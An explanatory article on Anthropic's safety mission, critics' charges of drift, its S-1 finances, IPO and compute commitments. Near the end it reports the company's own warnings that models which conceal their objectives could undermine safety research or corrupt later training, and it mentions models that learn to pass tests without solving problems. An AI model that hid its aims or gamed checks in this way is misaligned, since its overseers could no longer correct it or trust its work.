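# Anthropic's commercial growth, its Gulf investors and the charge that it betrays its safety mission

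## What did Anthropic say it was for, and what is it accused of?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, reason, code and carry out tasks on a computer. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021. Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela became president. The founders had disagreed with OpenAI about its direction and about AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers didn't intend.

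Less than six years later, in November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its backers include Amazon, Google and the state funds of Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Critics say that a safety project has become one more competitor in a race it had warned about. The company replies that commercial success at the frontier (among the few companies able to build the most capable models of the day) was always part of the plan.

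The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, an unusual kind of for-profit Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, published the wording of Anthropic's purpose from certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state. In 2021 the purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates, up to 2024, have "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Building advanced AI responsibly is itself the public benefit under this wording, so nobody can show a breach of the charter just by pointing out that Anthropic builds and sells powerful models. Directors must weigh the public purpose, but the duty to balance doesn't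 specify how heavily, which is one reason the founders also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect most of the board.

### The stated strategy

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023, the same month it released the first public version of Claude. The document is the fullest early explanation of why people who fear a technology would build it.

Anthropic's argument starts from a forecast of rapid AI progress. Several of its founders had worked on "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The computation behind the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and Anthropic guessed that it would grow another thousandfold over the next five years, or roughly fourfold a year. On that basis, it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. The company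 tended to think its forecast of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, but it admitted that working on AI might have biased it and that the whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded". It also argued that nobody could confidently dismiss the possibility of such progress. The forecast has held up well. By January 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI wrote much of Anthropic's own code.

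The strategy also makes sense only if powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part. Otherwise, the obvious way to reduce the danger is to stay out. In 2023 the company mostly left that claim unstated, writing that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the one it expected. Amodei made the claim in full in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company holds back, others will build it "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies holds back, authoritarian countries will carry on.

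This too is a forecast, and a much harder one to check, since it concerns a world without Anthropic. The word "nearly" implies that each additional frontier company speeds things up by some amount, and the most important unknown is whether that amount is trivial or serious. Anyone with a large stake in an AI company has reason to find the forecast convincing, though that doesn't make it false. Anthropic has elsewhere called its position "a calculated bet", in a passage that kouteiheika, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, quotes with some scorn. The bet is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, careful developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to careless ones.

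Anthropic says being at the frontier matters because that is where the useful safety research happens. It argues that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge its own answers against written principles. Anthropic also says that researchers have to see how well a method works as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of it. The company added in a footnote that renting access to somebody else's model is not enough, because studying a model's inner workings or retraining it requires having built it. Outsiders could test these empirical claims by checking how many of the important safety results depended on having a frontier model in-house.

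Deciding how much acceleration to accept in exchange for safety research is a value judgement that no measurement can settle, and Anthropic more or less presented it that way. The company described a "difficult trade-off" in which it must make every effort to keep safety-minded research from hastening the release of dangerous technology, but must not be so cautious that the most careful researchers only ever study systems far behind the best. In 2023 Anthropic could at least show that it had erred on the slow side. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it back for safety research, and begun releasing it once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. It also generally declined to publish research on making models more capable, so as not to speed up the field.

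Anthropic's strategy is usually summarized this way: frontier models are expensive, so the company needs revenue to keep building them. *Core views*, published in 2023, doesn't mention revenue. It notes that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, as a sign of how much room for growth remained. The argument for revenue is still hard to dispute, since somebody has to pay for a thousandfold more computation, and a company can get that money from customers and investors. But *Core views* doesn't say how much revenue the safety research requires, or whether there is any amount the company would be wrong to want.

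In a note on Anthropic's *Core Views*, Andy Matuschak pointed out that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Matuschak argued that if Anthropic meant to resist those incentives, it owed readers an explanation of how. Matuschak also found nothing on whether other laboratories would take notice of what Anthropic did.

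Anthropic's answer to that last complaint is the "race to the top", the idea that a careful company which also succeeds commercially will push its rivals to adopt better safety practices. *Core views* doesn't use the phrase. It comes closest when it says that developers may invest more in safety research if that research also makes models more valuable. By 2026 Amodei was saying that other companies had adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, and in a footnote he hoped for a race to the top in publishing "constitutions", the documents that set out how a model should behave. The prediction about rivals could prove wrong, and confirming it would require evidence that they adopted these practices because of Anthropic, not just after it.

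Amodei concedes in the same essay that competition between AI companies will keep heating up and will make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", the danger that AI systems act against human wishes of their own accord. He believes "the only solution is legislation". This is in tension with the idea of a race to the top, though one can hold both views. Competition may well spread safety practices that are cheap or that customers like, while squeezing out those that are expensive and don't help sales. But on that reading, the race to the top achieves much less than it first seems to, and the expensive precautions depend on lawmakers.

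*Core views* also described a range of possible worlds, from one in which existing techniques are almost enough to make AI safe to one in which nobody can control an AI much cleverer than people. In the worst case, Anthropic promised to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could prevent the development of such systems. Because the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, the company said it should always act as though it might be in that world until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This is probably the strongest commitment in the document, but it is vague, because acting as though the worst might be true could mean anything from more testing to closing the company.

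### Democracies and authoritarian states

Amodei's essays add another reason for staying in front, which is concern about who else might get there. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do, he described a strategy in which "a coalition of democracies seeks to gain a clear advantage". The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and keep adversaries from getting the same equipment. Military superiority would be its stick, and its carrot would be a share in AI's benefits for countries that joined its side.

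The essay of January 2026 is darker and more specific. Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or keep power: the Chinese Communist Party, then the democracies that lead in AI, then non-democratic countries with large datacentres, and then AI companies, including his own. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and that nobody should sell the Chinese government chips, chip-making tools or datacentres. He is milder about other undemocratic governments. Building datacentres in their countries might help democracies compete with China, he writes, but those governments could in principle seize them, so on balance "caution is warranted when placing very large datacenters in countries" with weak legal protections.

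That warning is about datacentres, and the essay doesn't discuss taking investment from undemocratic governments. Amodei had addressed that subject six months earlier, in a message to staff about seeking funds from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which later leaked. Whether the principle about datacentres should also apply to shareholders is open to debate.

The physicist Max Tegmark attacks the idea of the democratic coalition in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that an arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, is a "suicide race", because everyone loses if anyone finishes before learning how to control it. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that building carefully is "in genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead, and he proposes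 denying China chips for a few years and using the lead to build more carefully. The two disagree mostly about how likely loss of control is. Tegmark thinks AGI will probably come before anybody can control it, in which case it hardly matters whose AGI it is. Amodei considers loss of control a real risk, but neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively.

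### The charge

The people who accuse Anthropic of inconsistency do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some call the warnings a sales device. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* lists Amodei's picture of "geniuses in a data center" among the images AI firms use to promote themselves. Safety advocates who oppose racing believe the warnings and object to building the technology. Tegmark describes a split in which one camp wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thinks somebody will get there anyway. Critics concerned with human rights and war focus on whom the company arms. Current Affairs, for example, objects that Amodei explains the terrible power of these systems and then works to hand it to the American military.

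Evidence that clears Anthropic of one of these accusations may strengthen another. If Amodei believes his own warnings, the theory that they are marketing is weaker, but the safety advocates have a stronger case, because someone who sincerely fears catastrophe should be asked why he is building the technology at all. If he doesn't believe them, the safety advocates have been deceived. It is easy to see why people suspect marketing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reporting the January essay, set the warning about "almost unimaginable power" next to the news that Anthropic's latest products were the talk of Silicon Valley. When Michael Froman interviewed Amodei for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he raised the cynic's view that "mission first" is all marketing and asked for specific examples to the contrary.

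It is more useful to sort the accusations by what would prove them than by who makes them. One accusation is that Anthropic's statements contradict each other. Proving this would take two statements on the same subject, from about the same time, that no sensible reading can reconcile. An openly announced change of mind wouldn't count, nor would a different emphasis for a different audience, though emphasis can mislead. In a forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter complained that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's, while the benefits of AI got a long and polished essay. Another answered that Amodei had raised existential risk in written testimony to Congress and had signed a public statement about it. That looks more like selective emphasis than contradiction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found Amodei's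 2026 essay "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said and done before. This seems the weakest version of the charge, partly because a strategy that permits both speed and caution is easy to state consistently, so the consistency does Anthropic little credit.

A more serious version of the charge is that the company's conduct contradicts its statements. Evidence for this has to show that a particular act broke a particular commitment that was still in force. The best-known candidate concerns the release of frontier models. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI safety write, critics say that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It then released Claude 3 Opus and later systems that it described as advancing the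 frontier, without clearly acknowledging any change of policy. However, *Core views* contains no promise to release only second-best models. It reports that Anthropic held Claude back once and says that the company didn't wish to advance the pace of progress, which gives the accusation some support but isn't a commitment to stay behind. The accusation therefore rests on what people heard in private, and letters or named witnesses would support it better than published essays. The most persuasive evidence against it would be cases in which Anthropic kept a commitment to its own real disadvantage, since keeping one that was also good for business proves little.

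The remaining version of the charge is that Anthropic's commitments drift as the money grows. This could happen without a lie or a broken promise, through a series of revisions that each look reasonable but all go the same way, and Matuschak's point about incentives would explain why. The evidence for drift would be rules that weaken over time in step with competition or fundraising rather than new evidence about risk. A change of wording alone isn't enough, and the change from "improvement" to "long term benefit" in the certificate of incorporation hardly loosens the commitment. In 2023 Anthropic said that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met, and to let an outside body evaluate its models. The obvious place to look for drift is therefore its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on which safeguards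 a model needs as it grows more capable.

Amodei has given an innocent explanation for loosening the policy. He writes that experience with it taught the company that it is very easy to be "too rigid" and to draw lines that look silly in retrospect. That may well be true of rules written early for a technology that moves this fast. But a company giving way to commercial pressure would say the same, so judging the explanation requires knowing, for each change, what the old rule would have required, what following it would have cost, and what Anthropic had since learned about the danger. Changes toward greater strictness count as well. In a later essay on policy, Amodei writes that the transparency laws and chip export controls Anthropic had campaigned for "are not enough", which asks more of governments than he had asked before. Stricter commitments by Anthropic itself over the same period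 would be stronger evidence against the charge of drift.

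## How fast did Anthropic grow, and how should the figures be read?

Anthropic had very little revenue when it published *Core views* in March 2023. Its revenue was $41 million that year, $386 million in 2024, $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 800 times the total for 2023. Matuschak's argument concerns incentives to accelerate, and those incentives are now far larger.

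These sums are recognised revenue, meaning money the company has earned under accounting rules. They come from Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gives the yearly figures, and Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, gives the quarterly ones. The yearly accounts are audited, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 2026 figures are not.

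### Revenue and run rate

Before the S-1, Anthropic mostly published run-rate revenue, which scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. InterCapital, an investment firm, put the run rate at roughly $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic then announced $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April, $47 billion in late May and $65 billion in July. The last figure before the listing was $81 billion, as of 31 October.

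Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, about twice the $4.585 billion it earned over the year. Both figures were accurate, and they differed because sales had climbed all year and were far higher in December than in January.

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains the run-rate formula given in Anthropic's S-1. The company multiplies the latest 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. Anyone can now check the results against recognised revenue. Anthropic recognised revenue of $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would make $46.2 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate of late May. The two figures should be close if sales are growing steadily, because a 28-day window ending in late May sits near the middle of the quarter and should resemble the quarter's average. The run rates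 for the other quarters also fit recognised revenue.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Times four | Run rates from about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.040 billion | $8.2 billion | $9 billion (end of December) |
| January to March 2026 | $4.731 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion (12 February), $19 billion (3 March) |
| April to June 2026 | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion | $30 billion (April), $47 billion (late May) |
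| July to September 2026 | $16.956 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion (July), $71 billion (30 September) |

The first row is the total for 2025 less the first nine months, and the $71 billion is Ehsan's own calculation.

InterCapital reports that Amodei told CNBC the business had grown "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026 alone. That greatly overstates the growth that had already happened, since recognised revenue that quarter was 2.3 times the previous quarter's and 12 to 13 times that of a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that the 80-fold figure was annualised, because a business that triples every quarter for a year ends up 81 times as large.

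A run rate also doesn't show how firmly customers have committed. About four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, which a customer can cut at any time. At the end of September, according to Sacra, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, against a run rate of about $71 billion. A single unusual month can also distort the run rate. Willison (2026) cited an anonymous report in Axios of a client that had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it forgot to set usage limits for its employees. Multiplied by twelve, as Willison noted, that spending would add $6 billion to the run rate, or about an eighth of the $47 billion Anthropic was then announcing. The run rate can also include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds breaking its rules. Anthropic estimates, according to Sacra, that such customers brought in 5% to 7% of revenue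 over the first nine months of 2026.

Comparing run rates between companies is harder still. In September 2026 Anthropic's was more than $65 billion and OpenAI's more than $40 billion, but according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the two companies account differently for some sales made through cloud partners. A company that books the customer's whole bill reports more revenue than one that books only what remains after the cloud provider's share, even if both keep the same amount. The gap of roughly $25 billion is still meaningful, but it probably isn't an exact measure of Anthropic's lead.

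### What the sceptics said

The best-known doubter was Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter hostile to the AI boom. In May 2026 he wrote in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* that the company's reported first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion was "tough to reconcile" with its earlier announcements. A run rate of $14 billion in February implies revenue of about $1.17 billion a month, and one of $19 billion in early March implies about $1.58 billion. Even three months at the higher rate would total less than $4.8 billion, and January's revenue must have been well below that rate.

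Neither run rate covers March. If Anthropic earned about $1 billion in January and $1.5 billion in February, the S-1's total for the quarter leaves about $2.2 billion for March, a pace of about $27 billion a year. In April the company announced a run rate of $30 billion. The figures are consistent, but they imply growth so fast that it was natural to doubt them.

Zitron's other piece of evidence, more awkward for Anthropic, was a sworn declaration by its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. On 9 March 2026, in the company's lawsuit against the Department of Defense, Rao stated that its revenue to date was "exceeding $5 billion". flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed* (2026), a blog post restating Zitron's case, treated this as Anthropic's total revenue up to that day and compared it with the $19 billion run rate. But according to a Reuters report, which a Hacker News user quoted in reply to a post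 by latinodev, a person familiar with the matter said the $5 billion covered only 2023 to December 2025. The S-1 supports this, since its three yearly figures add up to $5.012 billion. Rao's statement was therefore true but out of date. Anthropic had probably earned around $3 billion more by 9 March, so people who took "to date" literally had good reason to be puzzled.

As late as 20 October, Scherer (2026) argued in *Block the IPO* that there was strong reason to distrust Anthropic's public statements about its finances, and that this gave the SEC legal grounds to stop the share sale. Willison had argued in May that the run rates were credible because Anthropic had published them in fundraising announcements, where lying to investors is a serious matter. Willison was right that the revenue existed. The audited accounts confirm the figures to the end of 2025, and the unaudited accounts for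 2026 match the run rates quarter by quarter. The accounts can't show that the revenue will last, and Ehsan notes Anthropic's warning in the filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

### The slower third quarter

Growth had already begun to slow. Revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and 47% from the second to the third. Some of the percentage slowdown was to be expected, because another year at the second quarter's growth rate would have taken revenue to about $410 billion a quarter. But growth also slowed in dollars, with Anthropic adding $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

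Anthropic attributes part of the slowdown to lower prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the amended filing as saying that price reductions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they account for only a small part of the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on the products, writing that users disliked several of Anthropic's models, customers had concerns about data retention with another, and OpenAI's rival model Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

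October's growth supports that guess a little. The run rate rose by about 9% between July and the end of September, then by about 14% in October alone. But a 28-day window exaggerates a single good month, so the recognised revenue for the fourth quarter will be a much better test.

### A loss of $80.7 billion

The S-1 also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, called it one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, but most of it arose because Anthropic became more valuable.

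Anthropic had raised part of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If a company borrows $1 billion on notes that will convert into a fixed number of shares, and the shares then triple in value, it owes its lenders shares worth $3 billion. Accounting rules make it record the extra $2 billion as a loss, though it has paid out no cash. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, attributes $72.4 billion of the half-year loss to such revaluations and reports another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. The revaluation charge measures the value the other owners gave up because the notes convert at the old share price, but it doesn't measure whether selling Claude is profitable.

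Accounting charges also made up most of the losses in the other periods. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports a loss of $42 billion for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic lost $23.3 billion, including $21.9 billion of revaluations, bringing its nine-month net loss to $104 billion.

Operating profit, which leaves out financing, is a better guide to the business. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, down from $2.14 billion a year earlier. It lost about $1.67 billion in the first quarter and made a profit of $974 million in the second. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million. The amended filing, as Rijo quotes it, attributes this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long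 contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. The donation charge alone was larger than the loss. The rise in computing costs relative to revenue is more telling. According to Sacra, revenue was 2.08 times spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third.

Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that excludes the donation charges and pay in shares. By that measure it made $2.46 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second. Pay in shares is a cost to existing shareholders, so the adjusted figure somewhat overstates the company's profitability.

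Anthropic's cash flow looks healthier than either measure of profit. Operations generated net cash of $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026 and $6.6 billion over the first nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Franzen notes that the company attributes part of the first-half improvement to the timing of customer receipts and supplier payments, which can reverse. Mowshowitz concludes from the cash flow that Anthropic is profitable. That seems a bit generous, since the company had an operating loss in two of the three quarters. But the loss over the nine months was under 4% of revenue, so it is fair to describe Anthropic as roughly breaking even while growing very fast.

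### From $61.5 billion to the stock market

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. In September 2025 it raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation (one that includes the new money) of $183 billion. It raised another $30 billion at $380 billion in February 2026, and $65 billion at $965 billion in May. Its valuation rose almost sixteenfold in about fourteen months.

Revenue grew faster than the valuation. The March 2025 valuation was about 41 times that quarter's annualized revenue, and the September valuation was about 33 times. In the two 2026 rounds, the multiple fell to between 20 and 21. Investors were paying less for each dollar of sales as the valuation climbed, which is some evidence against the idea that excitement alone was driving the price. Twenty times revenue is still a very high price for a company that roughly breaks even, and it makes sense only if growth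 continues for years.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. On the 17th, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced 980 million shares at $83, worth about $81.3 billion, and trading began on the Nasdaq on the 19th. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) reported a final total of $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

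Estimates of the company's value that day differ because they include different shares. At $83 a share, the existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. The more familiar figure of about $1.5 trillion is fully diluted, so it also includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Valuations in private funding rounds are usually fully diluted too, so $1.5 trillion is probably the right figure to compare with May's $965 billion.

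The share price has swung widely since. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* shows the shares opening at $111.50 on the first day and reaching $115.10. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that they fell as low as $73.85 the following week, below the offer price, and links the fall to a wider retreat in technology stocks. By 3 December they had reached a record of $123.18 and closed at $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). That is 44% above the offer price and implies a fully diluted value of nearly $2.2 trillion. The German market report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 index could push the shares higher. Such a rise would be weak evidence about the business, because funds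 that track an index have to buy whatever joins it. The price has moved so much within a fortnight that the market value on any single day is a poor measure of the company.

Anthropic needed the money to cover spending it had already committed to. Mowshowitz calculates that before the listing it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so years of building frontier models had used little of its investors' capital. But by the November amendment it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, with payments running as far as 2045. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. *Core views* left open how much revenue the company needed, but these contracts now set a minimum for what it must earn or raise, whatever its research requires.

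## What does Anthropic sell, and how could the business bear on safety?

Anthropic has to pay for its computing by selling Claude, mostly to businesses. Companies that build Claude into their own software or give it to their staff generally pay by use. Anthropic charges for every token that Claude reads or writes. A token is a fragment of text a little shorter than the average word. Individuals and small teams more often pay a monthly subscription. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts usage fees from enterprise customers at $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of revenue. The remaining revenue, roughly $3.2 billion, came mainly from subscriptions.

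Customers increasingly buy agents, which are programs that let the model work through a task on its own by running commands, checking the results and trying again. Anthropic's best-known agent, Claude Code, writes and edits software, while Claude Cowork handles office work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*, credits these two products with the company's growth. Agents suit a business that charges by use because they keep rereading files and their own earlier work, which uses far more tokens than a conversation. According to Franzen, Anthropic wants to move on to millions of autonomous collaborators, each handling assignments that last for weeks.

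Much of the growth has come from existing customers using more. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. In the twelve months to the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000. More than 1,900 of them brought in over $1 million, and about 250 brought in over $10 million.

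Claude Code's own share is harder to determine. When Anthropic announced its funding round in February 2026, it put the product's run rate at more than $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion. The company's run rate has since grown almost sixfold, so that figure is out of date. It also understates how much Anthropic depends on programming, because other companies pay to use Claude in their own coding products.

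Two of those companies may have provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology publication, cites a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus in which two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of that year's revenue, or about $550 million. Some investors have guessed that they were Cursor, a code editor, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. If they are right, the revenue was fragile, since both products let users switch to a rival's model. The customers' shares of revenue may well have fallen since, because each would have had to spend about $4 billion in the first nine months of 2026 to remain at 12%.

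### Why coding became the core

Programming suits language models partly because a computer can check much of the work by running automated tests. This helps in training as well as in use. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times, and its developers can reinforce the attempts that pass, without paying an expert to read each one. Legal advice and business plans cost more to grade. Tests are imperfect, and models sometimes learn to pass them without solving the problem, but testing still gives programming an advantage over most office work.

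Programmers are also expensive, and their employers are used to buying them tools. A business that pays an engineer $200,000 a year gains by spending $20,000 on tokens if that raises the engineer's output by more than a tenth. Few other customers can work out the return so easily, and even fewer can start using a product the same day.

The third attraction is that a model that codes better also helps to build the next model, because Anthropic's research consists largely of writing and running software. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, and Fortune (2026) put Claude's share of newly merged code at Anthropic above 80% in June. These figures overstate how far AI has taken over the research, because choosing which experiment to run matters more than writing the code for it. But Anthropic can hardly improve its main product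 without also speeding up its own work on more powerful models. *Core views* had described faster progress as a drawback that Anthropic would accept for the sake of safety research, but with coding at the centre of its business, the company also sells faster progress.

### Closing the loop

Anthropic calls the end point of this process "closing the loop". The more common name is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that today run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and that might one day build and train new models themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told Axios in May 2026 that he saw a better than 60% chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

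Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's S-1 closely, concludes that closing the loop is "the core business plan" and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This is his paraphrase, and other accounts of the filing are milder. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports only that Anthropic's success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a company that needs the best model also needs AI-assisted research if that is the fastest way to build one.

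In the amended filing, as Rijo quotes it, Anthropic also warns that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its own safety policy. Anthropic says the warning rests on internal estimates and on expectations for future models, so it deserves more weight than most warnings in the risk section of a prospectus. Those are usually weak evidence of what managers expect, because companies list unlikely disasters there to protect themselves from lawsuits.

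Critics can cite Anthropic's own warning that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a more specific warning from the company. Claude already does a growing part of Anthropic's research, including its safety research, and a model with aims its makers didn't intend "could undermine that work" or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure such problems may decline as a result.

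Critics argue that Anthropic justified building frontier models by the need to study their dangers, but now depends commercially on reaching the stage at which it thinks those dangers may become hardest to manage. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays this down in its S-1 and treats giving AI the right aims as a fairly ordinary engineering problem. Some critics have worked on the technology. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that frontier companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%.

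Anthropic's main answer is that it would support a pause only if several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune. It has also asked AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their successors. Scientific American reported that critics weren't convinced, and noted that the scale of the computing infrastructure would make a slowdown difficult to monitor or enforce. That scale could also help monitoring, because a very large datacentre is difficult to hide.

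The answer is reasonable if one accepts Anthropic's premise that rivals would carry on without it. But every rival can reason the same way. If each company expects to lose unless it closes the loop, none has a commercial reason to stop first, and Anthropic's restraint depends on an agreement that the leading companies haven't made. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as willing to bring in outside evaluators on its own, but as regarding slowing down as something the whole industry must do. Evaluators could warn the public that a model is dangerous, which would be valuable, but somebody would still have to decide to stop.

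### Thirteen years of revenue

The computing contracts make that decision more expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest total, $900.9 billion, from the amendment of 10 November. Anthropic's revenue is $67.8 billion a year at the third quarter's pace, so its commitments equal about 13.3 years of revenue. A widely repeated October estimate of roughly $800 billion would have equalled nearly twelve. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the total, which would bring it to almost sixteen years of revenue.

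Thirteen years of revenue sounds impossible to pay, but the timing of the payments matters more than the total:

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

Anthropic's computing bill will be hardest to cover from late 2027 to 2030. Revenue would have to rise by about 70% from the third quarter's pace to cover that bill alone, and roughly triple to leave as much room for other costs as Anthropic had in that quarter. Tripling looks achievable after twelvefold growth in one year, though growth is slowing and most customers can leave at short notice. Anthropic acknowledges in the S-1, as quoted by Kahn, that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

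If Anthropic held back a finished model for three months to investigate a safety problem, it would still be selling its existing models, so it would mostly lose growth. Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the delay set growth back by one quarter, and revenue then kept rising by the same dollar amount each quarter, revenue would be roughly $5.4 billion lower each quarter than without the delay, or about $22 billion over a year. The computing bill of nearly $6 billion a month would barely change, though Anthropic might save something on capacity rented at short notice.

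Anthropic could afford that. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and it raised about $118 billion more around the listing. EconoTimes reports that Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. That financial slack would also help with a voluntary delay, though he wasn't talking about one.

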